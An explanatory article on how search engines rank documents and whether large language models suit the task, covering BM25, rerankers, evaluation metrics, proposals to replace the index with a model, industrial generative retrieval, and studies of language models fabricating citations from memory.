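# Large language models in search ranking, and whether text generation suits it

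## How search engines rank documents and how ranking is scored

A search engine takes a query, usually a few typed words, and returns documents from a fixed collection, called the corpus, in order of relevance, meaning how well they meet the need behind the query. The documents may be web pages, scientific abstracts or short passages cut from longer texts, but all of them exist before the query arrives. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce new text, which looks like a different task. Some researchers would replace the search engine's index with a model that recalls documents from memory. Others would use a model to judge documents that an ordinary engine has already found. Critics reply that such models interpolate between the examples they learned from, while search only has to find what already exists.

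### From query to ranked list

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) presents a large dataset of real search questions. One example is a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". OSAP is Ontario's student aid programme. One passage that answers the question says that Canadian citizens, permanent residents and protected persons are eligible.

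Before anyone types this query, the engine goes through the corpus once and builds an index. For word-based search, the index lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. When the query comes in, the engine looks up the lists for "osap", "qualify", "canada" and the rest, and considers only the documents that appear on at least one of them.

A fast method, the first-stage retriever, then scores the remaining documents and keeps the best hundred or so, sometimes a thousand. A slower, more accurate model, the reranker, compares each of these candidates with the query and reorders them. The user sees the top of that list, traditionally ten results to a page. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes this retrieve-then-rerank sequence as nearly universal in large modern systems.

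Ranking is split into two stages to save computation. The MS MARCO corpus holds 8.8 million passages, so a model that has to process the query together with each passage would run 8.8 million times for one search. If the first stage selects a hundred candidates, the model runs only a hundred times. But *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) defines a reranker's output as a permutation of its input, meaning the same documents in another order, so a reranker cannot recover the passage about permanent residents if the first stage missed it.

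### What BM25 rewards and what it misses

The most common first-stage retriever is BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s. It adds up a contribution from each query word that occurs in the document:

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × tf × (k₁ + 1) / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The sum runs over the words t that the query and the document share. The factor idf(t), the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words, so "osap" counts for far more than "new". idf(t) equals log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 8.8 million passages, a word that occurs in a thousand of them has an idf about 4.4 times that of a word that occurs in a million.

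The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and document length. The term frequency, tf, is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and k₁ and b are constants that engineers set. With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, a common default, one occurrence in a document of average length multiplies the word's weight by 1.0, two occurrences by 1.31 and ten by 1.74. The multiplier never reaches 1.9, so stuffing a page with one word soon adds little to its score. In a document twice the average length, the multiplier for one occurrence falls to 0.84, because longer texts are more likely to contain any given word by chance.

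Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Lin and colleagues give the case of someone who searches for a "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote of "star-crossed lovers". The phrases share no words, so BM25 scores the match at zero. The OSAP query has the same problem. "New in Canada" describes a permanent resident's situation, but its only overlap with the list of eligible groups is "Canada" and "Canadian", which counts only if the software first trims both words to a common stem. Researchers call this the vocabulary mismatch problem. As a measure of its size, the 2025 study *Decoding Dense Embeddings* found that BM25 fails to place the marked passage among its first 1,000 results for 988 of 6,980 MS MARCO queries, or about one in seven.

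Dense retrieval is the main way to find relevant documents that don't share the query's words. A neural network turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions, and stores these vectors in advance. It then turns the query into a vector too, and the engine returns the documents whose vectors are nearest. Because training places texts with similar meanings close together, the vector for "new in Canada" can be close to the one for "permanent resident", though the phrases share no words. However, *SimLM* (2022) cites several findings that dense retrieval can fail to capture exact word matches, which matter for names, product codes and abbreviations like OSAP.

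*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested ten retrieval systems on data they had not been trained on and found that dense retrievers often did worse than BM25. *Latent Terms* (2026) still describes BM25 as surprisingly competitive with modern neural methods. However, "BM25" names a family of formulas, and results depend on the constants and on how the software prepares the text. On one MS MARCO leaderboard, two BM25 implementations scored 0.186 and 0.165 on the same task.

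### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of them. After "The capital of Italy is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Rome" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. To write an answer, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred runs.

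However, a model can rank passages without generating text. Its input can contain the OSAP query, one passage and a yes-or-no question asking whether the passage answers the query. In one pass, the model computes the probability that the next token is "yes". If that probability is 0.91 for one passage, 0.40 for a second and 0.07 for a third, sorting the probabilities ranks the passages. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) use this method to rank passages with ordinary chat models in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*. An earlier design, which Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval*, trains a model to answer "true" or "false" and uses the probability of "true".

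Such a score can be useful without being an accurate probability. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, as Dinzinger and colleagues point out, so a model that returned 0.091, 0.040 and 0.007 in the example would rank equally well. The absolute values matter only when someone uses them to make another decision, such as dropping every passage below 0.5.

The same probabilities can also be used to compute a score called query likelihood. The query is placed after the document, and the score is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each query token in turn. For example, the word "osap" is much more probable after a document about Ontario student aid than after one about gardening. Query likelihood predates large language models. Xu and colleagues describe a version based on word counts, in which a single query word missing from the document made the whole product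 zero, so researchers had to reserve a little probability for words that a document does not contain.

### How researchers test a ranking

To compare ranking methods, researchers need a test collection, which consists of a corpus, a set of queries, and human assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. The judgments can be yes-or-no or graded. In the Deep Learning track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, assessors use four grades. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) defines them for passages. Grade 3 passages are dedicated to the query and contain the exact answer. Grade 2 passages have some answer, but it may be unclear or buried in other material. Grade 1 passages seem related to the query but do not answer it, and grade 0 passages have nothing to do with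 it.

These grades are opinions, and Lin and colleagues cite a typical overlap of only about 60% between what two assessors mark as relevant, which is low for most labelling work. A system's score often changes quite a bit when another assessor's judgments replace the first set, but the order of the systems hardly changes. Researchers therefore trust comparisons between systems on the same collection but distrust a score quoted alone.

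No one can grade 8.8 million passages for every query, so TREC assessors grade a pool of the top results from all the systems that took part that year. Standard scoring software treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant. This puts a new kind of system at a disadvantage, because it may find good documents that no earlier system found. When Thakur and colleagues graded documents missing from the pool for a collection of COVID-19 papers, the scores of systems that do not rely on word matching rose significantly.

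Tests of rerankers also give every system the same candidates for each query, usually BM25's top 100, so any difference in score comes from the reranking alone. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) does this on 14 datasets. (Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities and writes no text.) The fixed list also limits how well any reranker can score, since none can recover a relevant passage that the list leaves out. In some settings this limit matters little. In *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021), the best team that searched all the passages itself scored 0.3% below the best team that only reordered 1,000 candidates from BM25.

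### Two ways to score a ranked list

Most of the experiments report nDCG@10, which stands for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. It starts from the discounted cumulative gain:

DCG@10 = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is the sum of the documents' relevance grades, each divided by a number that grows with the document's rank. The divisor is 1 at rank 1, about 1.58 at rank 2, 2 at rank 3 and about 3.46 at rank 10. Normalized DCG (nDCG) divides this sum by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

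For example, if a system returns three judged documents for a query with grades of 3, 0 and 2, in that order, the DCG is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4.0. The ideal order is 3, 2, 0, with a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26, so the nDCG is 4.0/4.26, or 0.94. If the system had put the irrelevant document first, for grades of 0, 3 and 2, the nDCG would have fallen to 0.68. Mistakes at the top lower the score the most, which fits the way people read a page of results, from the top down.

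Some researchers replace the grade in the formula with 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, so a top grade counts for 7 instead of 3. The first list above would then score 0.96. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the plain grade. Some papers report a score as 0.707 and others as 70.7, but in both cases a "point" is one hundredth of the full scale.

The other common measure is MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank. Each query's score is one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or 0 if nothing in the top ten is relevant, and MRR@10 is the average over all queries. For example, a query whose first relevant result is at rank 4 scores 0.25, and three queries with scores of 1, 0.25 and 0 give an MRR@10 of 0.42. The measure ignores everything below the first relevant result, so it suits questions with one answer but is not very informative for searches where the user wants several good documents.

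### The test collections

Four collections, or families of collections, supply most of the evidence on language models in ranking.

| Collection | Corpus | Test queries | Kind of query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO passages | 8.8 million web passages | 6,980 in the public development set | Questions typed into Bing, about six words long |
| TREC Deep Learning | The same passages in 2019 and 2020 | 43 in 2019, 54 in 2020 | Web questions, with grades from 0 to 3 |
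| BEIR | 18 datasets, from 3,600 to 15 million documents | 49 to 13,145 per dataset | Questions, claims, headlines, whole arguments |
| BRIGHT | 12 datasets, from about 7,900 to 414,000 documents | 1,384 in all | Long forum posts, coding and mathematics problems |

MS MARCO is the main source of training data for rerankers, with about 503,000 training queries. Human editors saw around ten passages for each query and marked the ones they used to write an answer, which left about one marked passage per query. Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge that unmarked passages in the collection probably answer the same queries. A system that ranks one of these passages first gets no credit for it.

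The TREC Deep Learning track takes the opposite approach, with few queries but more than 200 graded passages for each one in both 2019 and 2020. Papers call these two test sets DL19 and DL20, and the track continued with new queries until 2023. DL19 has 43 queries and DL20 has 54, so a few unusual ones can move the average, and a gap of a point or two between systems may be noise. For scale, BM25 scores about 0.50 nDCG@10 on DL19 and 0.49 on DL20 in the runs of Ebrahimi and colleagues.

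BEIR tests whether a method works outside the domain it learned from. In SciFact, one of its datasets, the system has to find abstracts that support or refute a scientific claim. In TREC-COVID, it searches 171,000 papers about the pandemic. In ArguAna, the query is an entire argument of about 190 words, and the system has to find the best counterargument. Methods that equate relevance with similarity, or with answering a question, fit this task poorly.

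*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) relies least on word matching. Seven of its datasets use StackExchange posts and the web pages linked from well-rated answers. A page counts as relevant only if every annotator agreed that it helps to reason through the problem. The other five datasets pair coding and mathematics problems with documentation, or with solved problems that depend on the same algorithm or theorem. The relevant document may share only an underlying principle with the query, not words or topic. In tests by Ebrahimi and colleagues, BM25 scores 0.065 on the competition mathematics set and between 0.13 and 0.28 on the five StackExchange sets they used.

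## The proposal to replace the search index with a language model

A search engine built in stages keeps its documents in an index and uses models only to search that index or reorder the results. By May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released, language models could already write fluent paragraphs. That month, four researchers at Google Research proposed in *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) to train one language model on the whole corpus to handle indexing, retrieval and ranking. They described the paper as a research proposal, not a roadmap for any Google product, and they did not build a system.

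### The complaint against lists and indexes

Metzler and colleagues argue that someone with a question would like to consult an expert but often turns to a search engine, which returns references to possible answers. The newcomer to Canada who asks about OSAP gets ten links and has to open them, find the eligibility rules and work out which category applies. Metzler and colleagues call this a significant cognitive burden. In their view, an engine only needs to rank results because it returns a selection of candidates instead of an answer. They limit this criticism to questions and consider a list of links appropriate for people who want a particular website or a shop.

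"Rethinking Search" uses the example query "what are the health benefits and risks of red wine". A search engine returns relevant pages with snippets. A language model of 2021 writes a coherent answer, but the reader cannot tell where it came from or how complete it is. The proposed system would write the answer and cite a source for each claim, as a good Wikipedia article does. The paper calls this system a "domain expert", meaning only that its output would match a human expert's in quality, whether or not the system understands anything.

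Their second complaint is about the word-based index, usually called an inverted index. It stores words and their positions, along with document titles and lengths, so a user can search for an exact phrase or for words in titles only. But it treats every word as an arbitrary symbol, so other software has to connect "qualify" with "qualifies" and add synonyms to the query. It also contains no grammatical information beyond what one can infer from word counts.

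Dense retrieval removes some of these limits, though Metzler and colleagues say it is often somewhat less precise. An engine that stores vectors still builds an index, fetches candidates and scores them. In their view, researchers had worked for decades on improving each step but had rarely questioned the sequence itself.

### Training in place of indexing

The technical part of the proposal opens with two questions. The first is what would happen if a search engine had no index at all and relied on a pre-trained model to hold everything in the corpus. The second is what would happen if retrieval and ranking merged into a single step that generates the response.

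Metzler and colleagues call the result model-based information retrieval. Training replaces indexing. Instead of building lists or vectors from the corpus, engineers train the model on it until the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, hold the content. Inference, which means running the trained model on an input, replaces retrieval and ranking. Given the OSAP query, the model returns the identifiers of the relevant pages or a written answer that cites them. Search engines in 2021 already used many models to interpret queries, represent documents and order results, but each of them worked on top of an index. The proposal would replace the index and those models with a single model.

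An ordinary language model cannot replace a search index because it doesn't learn which documents its information came from. Training on text teaches it that "blue" is a likely word after "The sky is", but not which documents contain that sentence. After reading Ontario's student aid pages, such a model might correctly complete a sentence about permanent residents but be unable to name the page that has the rule. The paper's subtitle calls language models "dilettantes" because they appear to know a lot but have no connection to their sources.

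Metzler and colleagues therefore ask for a "corpus model", which would learn relations of three kinds together:

- Term to term. These are the relations between words that language models already learn.
- Term to document. The model connects words with the identifier of a document, so it can go from "osap" and "new in Canada" to the eligibility page, or from that page's identifier to a description of its content.
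- Document to document. The model connects the eligibility page with, say, the application form. Links between web pages could supply the training signal, for example by having the model predict whether one page links to another.

The model could then read and write identifiers as it does words, which would allow one model to serve many tasks. Metzler and colleagues borrow this method from T5, a Google model that performs different text tasks according to a short label at the start of its input.

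| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | A query | Identifiers of relevant documents |
| Related documents | One document's identifier | Identifiers of similar documents |
| Summarization | One document's identifier | A summary in prose |
| Question answering | A question | An answer in prose |
| Relevance feedback | Queries paired with documents marked relevant, then a new query | Identifiers of relevant documents |
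| Query classification | Queries labelled with their purpose, then a new query | The purpose of the new query |

In the summarization row, the model receives only a document's identifier, not its text, so it has to recall the document well enough to summarize it. The last two rows depend on few-shot learning, the ability of large models to pick up a task from a few examples in the input. Metzler and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because many search systems have very little labelled data. They also expect a single model to cover several languages and to handle both images and text, which search engines usually index separately.

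### What its authors concede

Metzler and colleagues acknowledge that the language models of their time hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements, and cannot justify a statement by pointing to a document. They blame many of these limitations on the missing link between words and documents, which would make the corpus model a remedy. The argument is convincing for citation, since a model that has never learned identifiers has nothing to cite. It is weaker for hallucination, because a model that has learned identifiers can still attach a real one to a claim that the document does not contain. The paper itself lists hallucination among the unsolved problems.

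How to build a corpus model was also an open question. The obvious method, giving each document its own token, adds many parameters, because a language model's output layer, which computes the probability of each possible next token, needs a separate set of parameters for every token. If each set has 4,096 numbers, the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages add about 36 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the largest T5 model has. Metzler and colleagues suggest building identifiers out of smaller reusable pieces, or storing them in a separate memory module.

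A language model is harder to update than an inverted index when the corpus changes. Adding a page to an index means adding entries to some lists, and removing it means deleting them. Adding a page to a model means more training, which can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Removing a page is harder still. Privacy law or a court may require an operator to erase every trace of a document, and Metzler and colleagues had no method for doing that with a model. They add that engineers can usually predict how a word-based engine will treat a query, and can write a rule when it goes wrong, but that there is no obvious place to make such a repair in a neural network.

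Jane Park, a communications manager on Google's search team, told MIT Technology Review (2022) that the company had no plans yet to turn the new research into products.

### A narrower version that keeps the retriever

Two years later, a Microsoft team proposed merging most of the pipeline but keeping the index. *Large Search Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts with the problems engineers face rather than those users face. Modern search engines have separate components for interpreting queries, retrieving documents, ranking them in several stages, answering questions and writing snippets. Different teams often train and tune these components independently, which makes the whole system cumbersome to maintain. These engines also still do poorly on rare and complex queries.

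Wang and colleagues instead propose one language model, adapted to search, that handles everything after first-stage retrieval. It would receive the query and potentially thousands of retrieved documents and produce the parts of the results page. The prompt sets the task. For ranking, it contains numbered documents, and the model writes an order such as "2>4>1>3>6". Other prompts ask for an answer, a snippet, a list of related queries or a guess at what the searcher wants. Wang and colleagues expect the same model to write training queries and label documents for relevance as well.

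They stop short of the 2021 proposal because, they write, search without a separate index was "still in its infancy" and nobody had shown how to scale it to a large corpus or keep it up to date. Their own proposal avoids both problems, because the retriever can add and drop documents without any change to the model.

To show that the idea could work, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an openly available Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to do two of the tasks. For ranking, it read the top 100 passages from a dense retriever called E5 and wrote out the best five. On MS MARCO it scored 41.7 MRR@10, against 38.4 for E5's own order and 18.4 for BM25. Its nDCG@10 was 72.9 on DL19 and 74.0 on DL20, each about two points above E5's. For the answering task, GPT-4 scored the model's answers to the DL19 queries at 8.4 out of 10 on average, against 8.9 for the larger OpenAI model that had supplied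 its training answers.

These results are weak evidence for the central claim. Wang and colleagues compared their model only with first-stage retrievers, which almost any competent reranker improves on. They left out the reranker whose scores they had used as training labels, so the trial cannot show whether one general model ranks as well as a specialised one. The trial also covers only two tasks from a much longer list. They present it as a proof of concept and name high running costs, limited input length and hallucination as obstacles. Input length was a tighter limit in 2023, when they cited 32,000 tokens as GPT-4's maximum.

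### Answers caught on before index-free search did

The 2021 paper proposed that a search system should answer questions directly and that it should work without an index. These ideas do not depend on each other, and by 2023 researchers were treating them as separate branches of one field. Bénédict, Zhang and Metzler (2023), in *The First Workshop on Generative Information Retrieval*, distinguish between systems that retrieve documents by generating them and systems that generate answers.

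Direct answers spread quickly. *Generative Information Retrieval (slides)* (2023), the abstract of a keynote by Marc Najork, one of the four 2021 authors, notes that established search engines and several newcomers had released systems that give direct answers, although critics had called the vision neither feasible nor desirable. *Foundations of GenIR* (2025) describes the vision as achievable to a significant extent and cites ChatGPT as an example, but ChatGPT supports only the first idea. In *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) note that conversational search engines necessarily have retrieval components at their core.

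Another way to do without an index would be to put the entire corpus into the model's input along with the query. This is unattractive for a large collection because the input would be so long. MS MARCO would come to 440 million tokens even at only 50 tokens per passage.

Generative retrieval, in which a model writes the identifier of a relevant document, descends directly from the 2021 idea. As *SSRL* (2025) puts it, this approach assumes that the model has memorized the corpus. Octen, a company that sells web search to software developers, recently restated the idea in *Octen-WebGR*. In that paper, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Metzler and colleagues, write that "the model itself is the index", and train a 4-billion-parameter model to generate the identifier of any of 201 million web pages. They build each identifier from two tokens, much as the 2021 paper had suggested, so 131,072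 new tokens are enough for the whole collection.

However, their argument for the design differs from the original one. They confine it to navigational queries, where the user wants one particular page, such as the New York Times puzzle that people look for by typing "nyt connections". Each query has one right answer, which comes from a fixed list and can be identified from past clicks. On these queries the model puts the right page first 59.6% of the time, against 46.5% for a dense retriever that also uses click data. But Metzler and colleagues thought ordinary search worked well for navigational queries. The model also learns from web addresses and the queries that led to them, not from the text of the pages. The results strongly support using a model as an index of destinations, but provide little evidence about whether a model can hold the knowledge in a corpus.

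### The case for merging the stages

Chinese internet companies have taken up the other half of the technical proposal, the merger of retrieval and ranking. In *UniSearch*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach at Kuaishou, a short-video platform. Each stage of a conventional engine has its own model and training objective, they argue, so the stages can work against each other, and every additional stage adds delay and maintenance. They train one system to produce video identifiers from a query. In a seven-day test on live-stream search, it replaced the entire pipeline for 10% of traffic and raised the number of plays by 3.31%, which they describe as the product's largest gain in recent years.

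That is evidence that one model can replace the stages, at least for a pool of about 500,000 live streams. For short videos, where the pool is around a billion, Chen and colleagues were more careful. They added the model to the existing pipeline and switched off some of the older sources. The live-stream system still uses the old ranker during training to score the new model's results, and those scores form part of the reward the model learns from. *OneSearch* (2025) describes a similar end-to-end model that is also in use, for Kuaishou's shopping search.

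In *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (2026), engineers at the shopping platform Taobao revive the argument for using one model for many tasks. They say a model that learns only one kind of match, such as visual similarity, needs another model or a routing rule for every other kind, and routing mistakes carry over into the results. Their model takes a photo and a written instruction, infers what kind of match the shopper wants and generates product identifiers.

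Articles are a harder case than products. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WeSearch*, describe the system that now serves all searches in Tencent's WeChat app, over billions of documents. They call it "model-centric" and store the data used to narrow down and compare documents as model parameters, which seems close to the 2021 vision, but they decided against generating identifiers. An identifier built up in steps places each document on a single path from broad to narrow topics, and an article may cover several topics. If the model picks the wrong branch at the first step, it can no longer reach the right document. The system instead finds groups of documents whose vectors are near the query's, scores the individual documents in those groups, merges them with the results of a word-based search and passes the list to a separate ranking stage. In a month-long test on full traffic, article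 clicks per user rose by 2.27%, and the cost of retrieval fell by 41%.

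## The objection that generation interpolates and search does not need it

WeChat's engineers decided against generated identifiers because one wrong step in generation could make an article impossible to retrieve. A broader objection, which applies even to a model that has learned its corpus well, is that language models write by interpolating, and anything that lies between two documents is useless as a search result.

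Interpolation means estimating something unknown from known examples on either side of it. If a thermometer showed 10 degrees at eight o'clock and 14 at noon, 12 is a sensible guess for ten o'clock, because temperature changes gradually and there must have been some temperature at ten. The same method fails on a street whose only houses are numbers 10 and 14, because the average is 12 and no house has that number.

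### Where the objection comes from

The best-known version of this objection comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. His New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) describes how workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house in 2013. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The photocopier used lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by permanently discarding information. It stored a single image for regions that looked alike, including the three labels. Because the wrong labels were sharp, the workers had less reason to suspect them than if the copy had been smudged.

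Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet forever and wants to keep the whole web on a server with one per cent of the necessary space. A program could do this by storing statistical regularities in the text instead of the text itself. The owner could ask it questions and get the gist of the web, but a search for an exact quotation would always fail, because the program has not stored the words. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this program. He compares its hallucinations to the photocopier's incorrect labels, and says a reader can spot them only by checking the original.

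Lossy formats fill gaps by interpolation. An image program replaces a lost pixel with the average of its neighbours, and Chiang thinks ChatGPT does the same with prose. When a user asks for an account of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it writes text that would lie between the two. Nobody minds that this text is new, but someone looking for facts would. Chiang was not sure that engineers could remove the kind of blur that introduces falsehoods while keeping the harmless kind, which restates a source in other words. A compressed copy of the internet would be worth having if the internet were about to vanish, but since it isn't, he asks "how much use is a blurry JPEG, when you still have the original".

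François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, makes a similar comparison. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, he calls a language model a "continuous, interpolative kind of database", and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he called it a "big interpolative memory". An ordinary database holds separate entries, and a lookup returns one of them or nothing. In Chollet's picture, training places the data on a curve where neighbouring points have related meanings, and a prompt selects a point on it. Users can therefore get out more than anyone put in, though some of it will be wrong or meaningless. He attributes both generalization and hallucination to interpolation. His post is about writing prompts, not search engines, but Chiang's reader of facts would want to avoid a lookup that can land between entries.

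ChengXiang Zhai, who studies search at the University of Illinois, describes hallucination in *Large Language Models and Future of Information Retrieval* (2024) as "over generalization", which helps when writing a poem but does harm when giving medical information. His main reason for thinking that models will not replace search engines is different. A trained model contains nothing about an article that appeared five minutes ago, and retraining it every few minutes is not feasible. Users also want to see the source of an answer, and unless the model can remember all its sources, something has to retrieve them.

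Zhai concludes that models should learn to operate search engines on behalf of users. He compares a model working alone to a student in a closed-book exam. Students don't memorize data for an open-book exam, and he thinks engineers should train models not to spend parameters on facts that a search engine can supply. He welcomes models in other parts of search, such as suggesting query words, asking what the user meant and summarizing results. He also expects models to write better keyword queries than people do, which might make plain keyword search good enough without complex neural ranking. That would remove much of the need for rerankers, but Zhai offers this as a possibility and has no experiment to support it.

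### The argument in premises

None of the three sets out a formal argument, but their remarks combine into one with three premises:

1. The right output of a search is a member of a finite set, the documents in the corpus.
2. A model that generates text can return points between members of that set.
3. Nothing exists between two documents, so a blend of two documents is a false reference.

The conclusion is that generation gives a search engine a new way to be wrong and nothing in return.

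The first premise is true of a list of results but not of a written answer, since there are many correct ways to tell a newcomer to Canada whether she qualifies for OSAP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow made a similar reply to Chiang on the blog Computational Complexity, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). He argues that many possible Wikipedia articles on a topic would be as good as the existing one, and ChatGPT only has to produce one of them. He compares this to adding water to frozen orange juice concentrate, which gives back some version of the juice. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho accepts the comparison with compression. But he points out that a mismatch with the original, which nobody wants in a photograph, allows a language model to produce good sentences that were not in its training text. Both replies support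 using a model to write prose, but not to name documents, because the only acceptable outputs there are documents that exist.

Suppose two papers fit a query equally well, one by Adams in *Heart* in 2019 and one by Baker in *Stroke* in 2021. A conventional search engine that cannot rank one above the other lists both. A model that writes one citation from memory has to produce an author, a year and a journal. If each were picked independently, with even odds, the model could write eight different citations. Only two of these are real, so three times out of four it would mix details from both papers and cite one that doesn't exist, such as Adams in *Heart* in 2021.

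In practice a language model does not choose the parts independently, since the probability of each token depends on the text before it. Once it has written "Adams", the year 2019 should become much more likely. If the model gets the year right 90% of the time, and then the journal right 90% of the time, the citation is real in 81% of cases. But real citations are longer, with a title, several co-authors and an identifier. With ten parts at 90% each, only 35% come out right. When the model is wrong, it recombines pieces of real records. It is unlikely to average them, as in Chiang's pixel example, and write 2020, the midpoint of the two years. This makes its errors harder to spot.

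İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls such a citation a chimeric reference and found nine of them in 50 recent survey papers about language models. The example below shows one beside the real paper it distorts. EMNLP and ACL are both conferences on language processing.

| Part | As cited | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling | Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners |
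| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Venue | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
| Identifier | Correct form for EMNLP | A different one |

REPE is a real method, and the false identifier has the right form for the venue. In two other cases the citation has the correct identifier for the paper it distorts, so a program that only follows the link would accept it. Reference lists don't record who or what wrote them, so a language model is only the likely source. Such references are rare in print. İlter found 13 fabricated references, including the nine chimeric ones, among the 9,012 he could check, and 11 of the 13 were in two papers. An earlier version of the same audit put the rate of untraceable citations at 17%, but most of those were software errors in reading citations from PDF files.

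### How often models recall a real document

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the second premise directly. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it from memory, without web search. They then looked for every title in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% cited a paper that the team could not find in any index. Another 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it. The rest gave a real title without a working identifier, or were refusals.

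The test measured whether the cited papers exist, which is what the second premise is about, not whether they were good search results. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a known fabrication, so there was no original to recover. Topaz and colleagues also did not check whether the real papers supported the surrounding text.

Language models can now produce exact citations, though Chiang wrote that a search of the compressed web would never produce an exact match. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses. His comparison with compression still fits the pattern of errors quite well. He notes that losses in a compressed file become more visible as the file gets smaller, and for every developer that supplied models of several sizes, the smallest recalled the fewest real papers. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example,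 rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. Topaz and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled real papers 76.6% of the time, almost as often as Opus 4.6, but got the authors right in only 28.7% of them, compared with 78.7% for Opus. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

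A model can also decline to answer, much as a search engine can return no results. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the prompts and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all its responses. Fabrications still made up 21.3% of the responses in which it gave an answer.

### What has overtaken Chiang and Chollet

Chiang's other evidence was arithmetic. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, got only about 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right and did not seem to carry the 1. He concluded that it could approximate arithmetic superficially but did not grasp the principles. That was a fair description of GPT-3 but not of the models of 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in the mathematics of networks. The model could not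 have reproduced that proof from the web, because no web page contained it.

Chollet's claims about new problems have also become dated. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a language model as "helpless" before anything without a direct equivalent in its training data, and gives an accuracy of about 70% for models that add numbers without running code. Chollet created the ARC puzzles to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, using ARC Prize's standard software. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software.

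Chiang also proposed a test for his analogy. If companies became willing to train new models on the output of old ones, and the new output was as good as the old, the comparison with a JPEG would no longer apply. He guessed that OpenAI would keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. Training on model output has since become common. For example, the Microsoft team that proposed a large search model trained it on answers from a larger OpenAI model. Their model scored slightly below the larger one, so in that case the copying did lose some quality.

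This progress in mathematics and puzzles does not carry over directly to recall. Chiang's essay gives the reason in its example of a file containing a million sums. A program could compress the file by working out the rules of arithmetic, which would reproduce every sum in it and any new one. But no rule yields the third author of a paper. A model has either stored that name or has to guess it, and the invented co-authors in the biomedical test look like guesses. A model can therefore reason well enough to solve problems that GPT-3 failed and still be unable to cite a paper correctly from memory.

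### Interpolated outputs and interpolated scores

The second premise is about a model that writes its result. A model can also score a document against a query, and it has to interpolate to do so.

MS MARCO's passages and training queries form some 4.4 trillion possible pairs, of which editors marked only about one in nine million as relevant. A new query has no marked passages. Any method that learns relevance from examples must therefore estimate the score of a new pair from the pairs in its training data.

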